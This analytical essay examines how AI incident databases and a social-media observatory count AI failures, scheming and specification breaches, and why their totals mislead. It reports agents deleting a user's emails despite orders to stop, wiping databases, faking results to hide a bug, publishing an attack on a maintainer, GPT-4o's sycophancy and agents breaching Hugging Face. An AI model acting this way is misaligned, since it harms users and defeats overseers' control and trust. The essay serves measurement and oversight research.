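Coverage of the same kind of error depends on what happens next. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Armed police came and handcuffed him. The paper calls the model's error ordinary and blames the severity of the incident on the lack of a human check before the police response. If a guard had looked in the bag first, the system would have made the same mistake, but probably nobody outside the school would have heard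 about it. A database of such cases therefore reflects how institutions react to errors as well as how often models make them.

Journalists also prefer what is new. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, used software to group the reports in AIID by subject and tracked the groups over time. In 2015 and 2016, the main subjects were racist and sexist results from search algorithms, accidents with robots, and self-driving cars, which stayed prominent throughout. Coverage of robots fell sharply after 2018, while broader social problems, such as police forces using algorithms to predict crime, gained attention. Reports on ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023.

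Business students wrote the analysis for AIID's blog, and it was not peer reviewed, so it is better evidence of broad shifts than of exact dates. They interpret the drop in robot stories as a change in what journalists cared about. That reading is plausible, since robots are unlikely to have stopped hurting people in 2019. The students also warn that a dip in AIID's reports for 2022 came from a limitation in data collection, so the database's capacity to process reports also affects what it includes.

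A preference for novelty is a particular problem for counting violations. Suppose newspapers report the first five cases of a chatbot insulting a user and then stop. A database would contain five entries whether the chatbot later insulted nobody else or another 5,000 people. Common violations affect a violation rate the most, but once a kind of failure is familiar, new cases make the news only if they involve a death, a lawsuit or a famous victim.

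Many breaches of a model's specification are unlikely to become news. A chatbot may flatter its users slightly too much in millions of conversations, or answer confidently when it should have admitted uncertainty. Each breach is small, nobody can point to a moment when it caused harm, and the user may have enjoyed the conversation.

The human-rights studies used the terror scale as a separate, if imperfect, measure of how severe repression was in each country. A press-based AI database has no separate measure of how severe AI failures are. It is reasonable to expect that severe failures get more coverage than mild ones, as severe repression does, but the entries can't show how much more.

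### The same subject in two databases

Ledford searched AIM and AIID for incidents that affected workers and found 600 in AIM and 57 in AIID. The gap looks even odder because the AIM search covered only the United States from January 2023 to August 2024, while the AIID search covered the whole database.

Different definitions explain at least part of it. In AIM, he used the incidents that the system had automatically marked as affecting workers. These covered both people under pressure at AI companies and people whose jobs AI had changed. They also included threats that had not yet materialised, which made up 35% of the 600.

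AIID had no such category, so Ledford built one. He searched the text of its news reports for seven terms, including "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", which reduced 721 incidents to 126. He then kept only those where AI had already contributed to harm or risk for workers, and excluded disputes over the management of AI companies, leaving the 57. Searching by term could miss relevant incidents or pick up irrelevant ones. All six incidents containing "scheduling" concerned labour, but only 11 of the 33 containing "compensation" did, partly because the word also appears in stories about payments to consumers.

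Without the future threats, AIM would still have about 390 incidents, nearly seven times the AIID figure. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the broad worker category and some from the larger number of articles that AIM takes in. To separate the two effects, someone would have to apply one definition to both databases by hand.

Ledford also suspects that AIM over-represents the entertainment industry. Hollywood writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and the press covered the strikes heavily. AIM listed workers as affected in 70% of the future threats it recorded in arts, entertainment and recreation, a particularly high share. Warehouse workers may well face more actual harm from AI than screenwriters do, but they are less likely to appear in the news.

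The imbalance is even larger in Jiao and colleagues' study of children. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly might have. Of these, 1,143 came from AIM, 47 from AIID and 141 from AIAAIC, a separate database of AI incidents and controversies.

| Subject | Incidents from AIM | Incidents from AIID | AIM divided by AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents, mid-2026 | 9,218 | 1,460 | 6 |
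| Workers | 600 | 57 | 11 |
| Children | 1,143 | 47 | 24 |

The last column ranges from 6 to 24, but it would be roughly constant if AIID were simply a smaller version of AIM. As a share of the mid-2026 totals, incidents involving children make up about 12% of AIM and 3% of AIID. These comparisons are rough because the researchers used different dates and definitions. Jiao and colleagues also removed duplicates, so some incidents that AIID holds may count only under AIM. Still, a policymaker's estimate of the share of AI incidents that involve children could differ by a factor of four depending on which database she used.

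Jiao and colleagues then classified each incident by type of harm and by what had gone wrong. Most harm to individual children concerned their dignity, their mental health or how others depicted them. This harm appeared more often alongside misuse, weak governance and poor conditions of use than alongside defects in the model. The researchers therefore conclude that testing models is necessary but can't catch the kinds of harm that the public record most often documents. They treat the findings on causes as provisional because the people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately on the causes.

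The selection of stories could produce a similar pattern even if model defects were far more common. In one of their cases, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. That case has identifiable victims, angry parents and a clear wrongdoer, all of which are missing when a tutoring program teaches a child bad arithmetic. The child's parents may never even notice. The researchers' practical point still holds for the documented cases, since the girls in Almendralejo had never used the app and no safeguard for its users' own safety would have protected them. But the same data give much weaker support for the conclusion that model defects matter less to children overall.

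### Databases built for learning

People who run incident databases can fairly reply that they never set out to measure frequency. AIID's founders were inspired by aviation, where investigators publish what they learn from accidents so that others can avoid the same mistakes. According to Richards and colleagues, AIID is intended for product managers, risk officers and engineers. The first case of a new failure is more useful to an engineer than the fiftieth of a familiar one, so a preference for novelty may even help. Amnesty's staff make a similar point about their work, and one manager called the organisation "an activist movement, not just for research and documentation".

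This is a good defence of the databases, but it doesn't help anyone who uses their totals as estimates. Chen and colleagues say that nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from AIID. An engineer can learn from a single well-described case that a failure is possible, but estimating how often it happens requires information about all the cases that nobody described.

The learning has not gone entirely to plan either. Aviation investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder, but a newspaper article about an AI failure rarely explains what went wrong inside the system. AIID has encouraged the companies involved to submit official responses to fill this gap. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of incidents added since the effort began had any response. Of the 163 reports that editors had marked as responses, only five met AIID's core definition of one, and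 no company seemed to have submitted any of them directly.

Richards and colleagues therefore propose using the entries to study who gets blamed, who apologises and who demands a change in the law. They argue that news articles are good evidence on these questions, though they may be poor evidence about software. Incidents where one organisation had both built and operated the AI system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a response. Responses were more common than expected where nobody knew who had built or used the system, as with many deepfakes. The researchers conclude that having someone identifiable to blame doesn't make a substantive response more likely.

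They also noticed that the response could depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay harmed users, but opened an internal inquiry after one of its products harmed an organisation. They call their evidence on this point tentative, and they accept that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. To reduce the problem, they compare incidents that got a response with similar ones that did not.

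Such comparisons may not remove reporting bias entirely, because public reaction can also decide which incidents reach the press. Suppose newspapers cover almost any incident involving a famous technology company, but cover an anonymous deepfake only once parents and politicians are protesting. The recorded deepfakes would then show a stronger public response than the recorded company failures, even if the two kinds of incident provoked equal protest on average. This could explain some of the difference that Richards and colleagues found.

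Reporting bias is less of a problem for individual cases than for counts. In one case, a student at Westfield High School in New Jersey said she was among more than 30 girls whose photos someone had manipulated into fake nudes. She and her mother lobbied lawmakers, and the state committed to drafting a new law. The US Justice Department said existing law on child pornography already covered such images, but could not point to any prosecution under it for AI-generated material. Those facts help to show where the law left victims without a remedy, regardless of how many other schools had the same problem.

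## What can be counted from screenshots that users post online?

Users who catch an AI model misbehaving can publish the evidence without waiting for a journalist to report it, and many post screenshots on X (formerly Twitter). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, collects these posts in its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

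In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe how the observatory works and what it found between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what the system's users or developers want. Clear cases are rare, so they also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may show only misalignment or only concealment. For example, they count a coding agent deleting files after its user told it not to, even if the agent doesn't try to hide it.

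The researchers argue that press-based databases miss most technical failures of this kind. Entries can also take weeks or months to appear, whereas software can detect a post on X within minutes.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The observatory narrows its material down in four steps.

| Step | What gets through | Number left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Posts with the right words and an image or chat link | 3,391,950 posts | – |
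| First model | Posts that might describe scheming | 183,420 posts | 5.4% |
| Second model | Posts that score at least 5 out of 9 | 895 posts | 0.5% |
| Merging duplicates | One entry per event | 698 incidents | 78% |

The keyword search looks for posts that mention AI and contain a term connected with scheming or alarm. The scheming terms range from "reward hacking" to everyday words such as "lie", "plan" and "problem", and the alarm terms include "yikes" and a skull emoji. Posts must also include an image, but any image is enough at this stage, so the search could return a joke about killer robots with a film still attached and would miss a developer's careful text-only account of how an agent wiped her database. The scheming and alarm terms are in English, so the search will also miss most posts in other languages, and it doesn't cover Reddit or GitHub.

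A cheap language model then discards posts clearly unrelated to scheming. The researchers instruct it to keep doubtful posts because the next step is stricter. They don't report how many genuine cases it discards.

A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the remaining posts, including the text in their images, and scores each from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. Its instructions are to give 0 to any post without a transcript and to mark down ordinary errors, complaints about political bias, adverts, jokes and "jailbreaks", in which a user tricks a model into misbehaving. To score 5, a post must provide clear evidence, and scheming-related behaviour must be a more plausible explanation than a mundane one. The evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. About one post in 205 reached that level.

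Of the 698 incidents, 516 (about three quarters) scored exactly 5, the cut-off for inclusion. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. With a cut-off of 6, the observatory would have reported 182 incidents. Neither cut-off is wrong, but 698 is the number of cases that one model rated at least moderately convincing.

All of this happens after a user has noticed something and decided to post it. The researchers say that X users tend to be technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, that confidentiality stops many developers from sharing transcripts, and that less technical users may not realise that what they saw was unusual. Most of the cases recorded in 2026 came from software developers using AI at work, according to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper. The researchers conclude that they almost certainly undercount the behaviour, and they are probably right.

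Scheming is also covert by definition, so users mostly post the attempts that failed. If an agent lies about having run a test and its user believes it, the user has no reason to post a screenshot. The count could fall as models get better at deception, and the researchers expect that users may at some point no longer be able to spot scheming easily.

### A single story with 112 posts

Users on X repeat popular stories, so one event can produce many reports. The observatory's software first sorted the 895 posts into 809 groups whose summaries used similar wording. It then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, if their dates were close enough and their wording overlapped, which left 690 groups. A final review of the groups with three or more posts split some and merged others, bringing the total to 698. The researchers call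 this review manual, although they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

The largest group concerned an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running AI agents. The agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails from its user's inbox and ignored her repeated orders to stop. This story accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Merging them into one removed 111, more than half of all the duplicates the observatory found.

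The review also erred in the other direction, splitting a group of five posts about Replit, a company that makes a coding agent, into five incidents. One post reported that an agent had deleted a production database, and another reported the same deletion two months later. A third described an agent wiping a codebase, and a fourth followed up on that. The fifth was a round-up of destructive acts by several companies' agents. The five entries therefore seem to cover two separate events and a summary. The first post may itself describe an older event, since the researchers also cite a *Fortune* article from July 2025 about a Replit agent that wiped a company's database.

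A few errors of this kind make little difference to a total of 698. But virality also has an effect that no method of merging can remove. After thousands of people read about the agent that deleted the emails, some will recognise similar behaviour in their own agents and know that others want to hear about it. Their posts describe separate, genuine events, so the observatory is right to count each one, but many of these events would have gone unrecorded a month earlier.

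The observatory depends on journalists much less than AIID or AIM does, but its entries are not fully independent of news coverage. One group of posts concerned a chatbot that reinforced a user's paranoid delusions, and the researchers' discussion of such harm relies on a lawsuit reported by Reuters.

### How reliable are the scores?

To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts with the same 0-to-9 rubric. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Nine models then rated the same posts, and the researchers compared each model's ratings with the experts' consensus, which was usually the average of their two scores. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, at 0.77.

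This is decent evidence that the model ranks posts much as an expert would. It doesn't show that the model is better than an expert, because the average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's score and so easier to agree with. The researchers also used the same 52 posts to choose the best of nine models, which makes the chosen model look a little better than it would on new posts.

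The bigger difficulty is that the 52 test posts were very different from the material the model had to sort. The researchers picked them to include an example of each behaviour they had identified, along with some posts that showed none. In the full set, more than 99% of posts scored below 5, so even a small error rate matters. If the model wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one in every 500 posts, the 183,420 posts would produce about 367 false alarms, or 41% of the 895 that passed. Fifty-two posts are too few to distinguish an error rate of one in 500 from zero.

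The true error rate may be much lower, because the instructions tell the model to choose the lower score when in doubt. A human check of 100 or 200 incidents, chosen at random from the 698, would give a direct estimate. The researchers read some incidents themselves, but mostly those with high scores or behaviour that particularly interested them.

### The 4.9-fold rise

The observatory's best-known result is a 4.9-fold increase in recorded incidents, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. This rise, from about two incidents a day to ten, is far too large to be due to chance.

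To check whether the rise in incidents only reflected more talk about AI misbehaviour, the researchers compared it with two benchmarks. Posts that passed the first model, which they treat as a measure of how much people discuss scheming, increased from 31,159 to 53,449, a factor of 1.7. Posts that mentioned AI and contained a negative reaction increased by a factor of 1.3. If incidents had only kept pace with the discussion of scheming, there would have been about 111 in the last month instead of 319.

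They also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts, which gave growth of about 47% a month. After they allowed for the volume of both kinds of post, the estimated growth fell to roughly 27% a month but was still statistically significant. General chatter may therefore account for part of the trend, but not all of it.

That excludes the simplest rival explanation, that X users posted more of everything in the same proportions, but it doesn't exclude a change in the mix of posts. The share of scheming-related posts with strong evidence rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, which could have happened in several ways without any model becoming more inclined to scheme.

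One explanation is that more people were using agents. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, so hardly anybody could have posted about it in the first month. By the last month it featured in several of the most striking cases, including the deleted emails. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also released more capable models for agents during the period. An agent with access to a user's inbox and files has many more opportunities to disobey than a chatbot that only answers questions. The exposure term in the first section's identity therefore went up, but the benchmark can't detect this because it counts posts about AI, not tasks people gave to agents.

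The evidence may also have improved. A coding agent typically leaves a log in which the user's instruction and the command that broke it appear a few lines apart, so one screenshot can capture both. A complaint about a chatbot's evasive answer is much harder to prove and would probably score 3 or 4. If users switched from chatbots to coding agents, more of their complaints would score 5 or higher, even if the models misbehaved no more often. The people posting may have changed as well. Software developers were probably among the first to use the new agents, and they are better than most users at recognising when an agent has exceeded its permissions and at saving the log.

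These effects multiply. If people gave agents three times as many tasks, and a violation was 1.6 times as likely to end up in a convincing screenshot, the count would rise 4.8-fold with no change in the violation rate. Both figures are invented, but they seem plausible for a period when a new kind of product became popular. The violation rate could also have risen or fallen.

The Centre would learn more from a benchmark closer to the incidents, such as the number of all posts with a screenshot of a coding agent's log, including those in which the agent did its job. If these posts also rose about fivefold, that would be enough to explain the growth in incidents. If they only doubled, a change in the agents' behaviour would be more likely, though a greater willingness to post failures could still explain the difference.

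Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They write that the rise could reflect more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in reporting or changes in how inclined models are to scheme. To estimate that inclination, they say, they would need to know how many times a model could have schemed but didn't, which they can't learn from posts on X. The Centre was less cautious when it launched the report. In a statement that survives in SoylentNews' *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents*, it called the trend "striking" and noted that the surge coincided with the release of more capable, more agentic models. The passage on the trend doesn't mention that people may have become more likely to report what they saw.

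### June, July and the Hugging Face breach

The Centre published new figures on 28 August 2026. According to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, and had identified 1,664 by 9 August. The headline gives 1,664 as the total for 2026, and Eastern Eye also gives more than 1,600 for the year, but the text of the IT之家 article doesn't give a start date for the count.

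The incident count rose very little between March and August, after growing almost fivefold over the winter. Incidents averaged 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, a record, but only about 7% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Press coverage, such as The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026), emphasised that July's total was almost double June's. But June was unusually quiet, averaging 5.3 incidents a day, about half the March peak.

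The fall between March and June is unlikely to mean that people gave agents half as much work. New models may have behaved better, the Centre may have adjusted its method, or users may have posted fewer screenshots once they had got used to agents making a mess. If posting can drop by that much for reasons unrelated to what models do, a recovery in posting could also have contributed to the rise that followed.

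There was an obvious reason for it to recover in July. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, and that the July incidents drew wider attention to loss of control. More cases soon followed. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a US think tank's analysis dated 6 August, discusses three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models and notes that several had come to light within a few weeks.

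The breach could have raised the count directly. The keyword list in the Centre's original paper includes "hugging face", "breach", "escape" and "sandbox", so if the list was still in use, a post about the breach with a picture attached would have matched. But few such posts should have passed the later steps. Most would have contained no transcript, and the observatory merges repeated reports of one event and excludes experiments, and the breach took place during an evaluation.

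An indirect effect seems more likely. Someone who had just read about runaway agents might look more closely at what her own coding assistant was doing, or post a screenshot she had taken in May. The observatory's filters would let these posts through, because they describe real and separate incidents.

In the published totals, the 30 days to 7 August contain 32 more incidents than the whole of July. Because that period leaves out the first eight days of July and includes the first seven of August, the first week of August must have had 32 more incidents than the first eight days of July. The news could have caused this increase, but so could a popular new product or steady growth over the summer. Daily counts would help, since the news can't explain a rise that began before the breach became public. It would also help to know when each event happened, not just when the user posted it. If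 many of the screenshots posted in late July were old, that would point to increased attention rather than a change in behaviour.

### Are these cases missing from AIID?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that AIID captured "only a small fraction" of the incidents they identified, and conclude that databases of this kind systematically under-represent scheming. They don't give the fraction or explain how they matched the two lists, but the counts alone make the claim plausible. AIID added 148 incidents of all kinds from May through July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). The observatory recorded 464 in June and July, all on a single subject.

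Some of the gap is deliberate. The Centre acknowledges that most of its incidents have caused no significant harm, so many would fall outside AIID's scope. The researchers say the gap is not a failure on AIID's part. To measure how much AIID misses within its scope, someone would have to identify which of the 698 incidents its editors would have accepted.

The OECD's monitor recorded the observatory's July total of more than 300 incidents as a single incident. It based the entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), on press coverage of the total.

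### What one screenshot proves

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a chatbot conversation in about a minute, because web browsers let users change the text of any page on their own screen. Misleading cropping is harder to detect, because everything in the picture may be real. For example, a screenshot may include model output describing a plan to deceive the model's owner but leave out the previous message, in which the user asked it to play a villain.

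The observatory relies mostly on its scoring model to filter out fakes. The model's instructions are to reject jokes and promotions, judge whether the evidence is plausible, and lower the score when context is missing. This probably catches clumsy fakes, but it won't catch a careful fake of an ordinary-looking failure, because nothing about it is implausible. The researchers accept that some inauthentic reports may remain and suggest contacting the posters when more certainty is needed. They compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients can report bad reactions to medicines. Regulators learn from those reports even though they can't verify every one.

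Share links are stronger evidence than screenshots. Several chatbots let users publish a conversation as a page on the developer's own site, where anyone can read it. The user can't edit the model's words, and readers usually see far more of the conversation than fits in a screenshot, including what the user asked for. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that such links can't be doctored or faked. That should be true of the text, but the page may not show instructions the user saved in the settings or anything that happened outside the chat.

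Share links exist mainly for chatbots. Agents that work in a command line or a code editor often have no equivalent, so when one deletes a database, the evidence is usually a screenshot. The researchers don't say how many of the 698 incidents are documented with share links.

An authentic transcript can prove that a behaviour happens outside the laboratory, which the researchers call a "real-world proof of existence". This matters because critics of earlier scheming experiments had argued that the artificial set-ups provoked the behaviour. One genuine case shows that the violation rate is above zero, but even 698 cases can't show how high it is without a figure for exposure.

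A transcript is also better evidence of what a model did than of why. Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted a user's entire D: drive after he asked it to clear a cache. The researchers concede that a misunderstanding could explain cases like this as well as scheming could. Another agent faked results to hide a bug it hadn't fixed and, when its user confronted it, wrote that it had done this "so you'd stop being angry". Models often agree with whatever a user accuses them of, so this apparent confession may not give the real reason. The researchers are similarly wary of chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, because these don't always reflect how it reached its answer.

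The one incident that scored 8 has much better support. An OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog, and the agent's owner later released the instructions he had given it. They did not explicitly ask the agent to do anything like this.

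## When is a recorded AI incident a breach of the developer's specification?

Scott Shambaugh's case is better documented than most incidents because both the agent's blog post and its owner's instructions are available. But deciding whether the agent breached a specification also requires knowing which model it was running and what rules that model's developer had published. Incident databases don't require their editors to check this. They record harm, so they can include incidents in which the model broke no rule and omit breaches that harmed no one.

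### Harm with and without a broken rule

AIID defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. The definition does not mention the developer's rules. Atherton and McGregor explain that an implicated system need not be the only cause. They tell editors to ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

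| | The model broke a rule | The model broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | ChatGPT allegedly reinforced the distress of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide | Scammers in Florida imitated a woman's daughter with a cloned voice and took $15,000 |
| No harm | In April 2025, ChatGPT flattered users who then did nothing about it | A ChatGPT outage inconvenienced its users |

The suicide and the scam both appear in an article by the technology magazine Voice&Data about AIID's entries for 2025. Raine's case belongs in its cell only if the allegations are true, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT contributed to his death. That denial concerns the harm, and it could be correct even if some of the replies broke OpenAI's rules. The replies could also have made things worse while following every rule. The transcripts would help greatly to determine whether ChatGPT broke a rule, but they can't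 establish why he died.

In the Florida case, the voice-cloning software may have done what its maker intended. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a deepfake scam can count as misuse "even if the generation tool functioned as designed". They normally exclude outages, however many people complain, unless the outage has serious consequences such as interrupting emergency care.

Breaches that harm nobody are probably far more common than harmful ones. The 11 April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires the model to get its facts right and gives naming Sydney as the capital of Australia as an example of a violation. Most such errors do no damage, and AIID normally excludes those that stay in testing or private drafts. If a chatbot invents a court case, AIID counts an incident if the lawyer files it but not if she notices the error first, although the chatbot did the same thing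 in both cases.

AIID also records near harms, but this captures only a few of these cases. Its editors count a near harm when something outside the system prevents the damage, as when a bank employee stops a victim from sending money to a scammer. They usually don't count a robot that detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down. By the same reasoning, AIID would normally not record a dangerous reply that a developer's filter blocks before the user sees it, even though the model may have broken a rule.

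### Deepfakes and missing specifications

Cybernews, a news site that covers security, sorted the 346 incidents that AIID recorded for 2025. According to Voice&Data, 179 of them (52%) involved deepfake impersonation. Of the 132 fraud cases, 107 relied on deepfakes. Only 37 incidents concerned violent or unsafe content, the category that includes chatbots' replies about self-harm. TechRound, a British business site, reports that misuse was more common than technical faults or accidental errors. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify AIID's whole collection, tags about half of the incidents as intentionally caused.

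A coder can't test most of these entries against a specification, because they don't name an AI system. ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the 346 incidents, and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each, so these four account for at most 68 incidents, or about 20%. Some of the 35 ChatGPT incidents concern copyright disputes in German courts, where the complaint may have little to do with how the model behaved in a conversation. Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to fill this gap by inferring a developer from the style of the output or a product's popularity.

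Misuse can still involve a breach. The Model Spec warns that a model may cause harm by following instructions, and it requires refusal or extra caution for certain kinds of request. If a user makes such a request and the model doesn't respond as required, the incident is both misuse and a breach. OpenAI's usage policies are a separate document covering how people may use its products, so a scammer who violates them hasn't caused a specification breach unless the model's behavior also violated the Model Spec.

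Many voice-cloning tools have no published specification, so a verdict of "no breach" would misleadingly suggest that somebody had compared the tool's conduct with a rule and found it acceptable. When Google's Antigravity deleted a user's whole drive instead of clearing a cache, it did almost exactly what OpenAI's Model Spec describes as a risk, where a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. But the Model Spec covers only OpenAI's models, so it doesn't apply unless Antigravity was running one. A coder therefore needs a third verdict, "no applicable rule", and should leave such cases out of both the violations and the exposure, because counting them as good behaviour would make the violation rate look lower than it is.

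### What a coder needs to see

Even when an entry names a model with a published specification, the coder must still find the right version. OpenAI published versions on 12 February, 11 April and 27 October 2025. Under the April version, a model should follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones. The date of a conversation is therefore only a rough guide to which version applies, and users generally can't tell.

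The coder must also work out which instruction takes priority. The April version has four levels of authority:

- Platform rules, including any system messages that OpenAI adds, come first.
- Instructions from the company that built the app come next. (The Model Spec calls this company the "developer", but it is usually OpenAI's customer.)
- The user's own instructions rank third.
- Guidelines come last. Even a hint can override one, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't have to add that swearing is fine.

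OpenAI places some of its default rules, including "Do not lie", at the user level, where an explicit instruction from the user or the app's builder can override them but a hint cannot. In one of the specification's examples, a company has told the model to call itself Fred and to deflect questions about whether it runs on GPT-4. A user asks, and the model replies that it isn't sure. OpenAI labels this compliant. In another example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive it, and the model says it is sure she will if the user is truly sorry. OpenAI labels this a violation. Someone who saw only the two replies could easily get both verdicts wrong, because the company's instruction is in a message that users typically can't see.

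The coder also needs the earlier conversation, in order, because a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level if the two conflict. In very long ChatGPT conversations, the software drops part of the history, and the user may not know which instructions the model can still read.

OpenAI labels some replies "minor issues" instead of violations, for example when the model says that Australia's capital is Sydney and immediately corrects itself. Two careful coders could get different totals from the same conversations if only one of them counted minor issues.

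### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first post about the episode, OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

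That post linked to the 11 April version of the Model Spec as the baseline for the model's behaviour, so this is the natural version to apply. But GPT-4o first came out in May 2024, so much of its training must have taken place before April 2025. A careful coder would check whether the February version contained the same rule.

The relevant rule is "Don't be sycophantic", a user-level default in which OpenAI tells the model to be useful instead of flattering people or always taking their side. The facts in a reply should not depend on how the user phrases the question. When users ask for an opinion of their work, the model should give constructive criticism. OpenAI's example of a violation, which would probably do little harm, is a reply that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it departs from the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

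It seems clear that the model as a whole broke OpenAI's rule. OpenAI described the conduct that the rule prohibits and said it had not intended the model to behave this way, and a company has little reason to invent such an admission. But OpenAI was describing a tendency, so the admission doesn't show that any particular reply broke the rule, or how many did. The rest of the model's conduct may not have followed the rules either, since the Model Spec warns that OpenAI's production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

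A single reply is harder to judge. Suppose a screenshot shows ChatGPT calling a user's plan to sell her house and open a cat café "brilliant" and mentioning no drawbacks. Whether the reply breaches the developer's specification depends on context the screenshot doesn't show.

| Outside the picture | Did the reply break the sycophancy rule? |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Yes, if the plan has obvious flaws |
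| She had asked the model to give her only encouragement | Probably not, because she overrode the default explicitly |
| She had seemed anxious but had not asked for encouragement | Yes, because a hint can't override this default |
| The company that built the app had told the model to praise every plan | Probably not, because the company outranks the default |
| She had asked for encouragement, but the software had since dropped that message | Unclear, because the model could no longer see the request |

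These verdicts cover only one rule. If she had written that she planned to stop taking her medication, a platform rule about physical harm might apply, and no request for encouragement could override it.

Even the full transcript may not be enough. Applying the part of the rule about factual questions means comparing the model's reply with the one it would have given to different wording, which the transcript doesn't contain. The coder would have to ask the same model the question again in neutral terms, preferably several times, because a model's answers can vary by chance. Outsiders could no longer do this once OpenAI withdrew the update from ChatGPT.

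Even a clear breach of this kind would qualify as an AIID incident only if it led to harm or nearly did. The user might have an incident to report if she sold her house because of ChatGPT's response, but not if she dismissed it.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that AIID's editors often have to work with missing facts. Under one scheme, analysts classified the technical causes of 188 incidents and marked each cause as known or only potential. Somebody coding breaches could do the same, and would probably mark most screenshots as showing only a potential breach. A second scheme classifies types of harm. Its designers repeatedly revised the definitions, which reduced disagreement between coders but didn't eliminate it. Judging a breach requires more context than naming a type of harm, so I expect at least as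 much disagreement about breaches.

### One episode or 300,000 replies?

The GPT-4o episode could count as one violation, because OpenAI released one faulty update, or each sycophantic reply could count as a separate violation. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. If one in a thousand of them received one such reply, there would be about 300,000 violations by the second count.

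As with Ball's testimonies, the total depends on the unit counted. If soldiers kill 300 people in a village, the massacre is one event with 300 victims, and there are more than 300 acts if the soldiers tortured some of the victims first. A country with one such massacre and a country with 300 separate murders have the same number of deaths, but the second has 300 times as many events.

AIID usually counts events. It has one entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Paeth and colleagues describe the tension between recording the scandal as a single incident and recording a separate incident for each family. The scandal is also hard to date, because nobody knows exactly when the authorities began using the algorithm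 or when the harm to the families ended.

Repeated failures of one product create a similar problem. The AI Incident Database held slightly more than 400 incidents in late 2022, when the team running it expected generative models to make its growth curve "vertical" and planned a category called "variants" to handle the increase. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. Editors can attach it to the known incident instead of creating a new one. They may still create a new one if merging would hide something important, such as a different place or a different official response. When editors don't know which system was involved, Atherton and McGregor recommend linking the two incidents as related.

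This saves editors a lot of work, but it removes the information needed to calculate a violation rate. A model that breaks the same rule in the same way 10,000 times produces one incident and 9,999 potential variants. If editors apply the category consistently, the number of incidents is closer to a count of the different ways systems fail than to a count of failures.

Other rules can raise the total. Editors may create one entry for a disinformation campaign and another for a single deepfake within it, if the deepfake is important enough for people to look it up separately. Adding up the entries then counts that deepfake twice. A later lawsuit or official investigation doesn't create a new incident, though, because editors attach it to the original as another report.

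The self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much a count can depend on the unit. Of the 12 matching AIID entries for 2025, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites, which cover a general pattern. Two of the composites account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. One was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. That statement is a weak basis for counting harms, because a user in crisis who receives a good reply doesn't belong in the total.

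The researchers also searched AIM, where 77 entries for 2025 came down to three individual cases once they had removed composites and duplicates.

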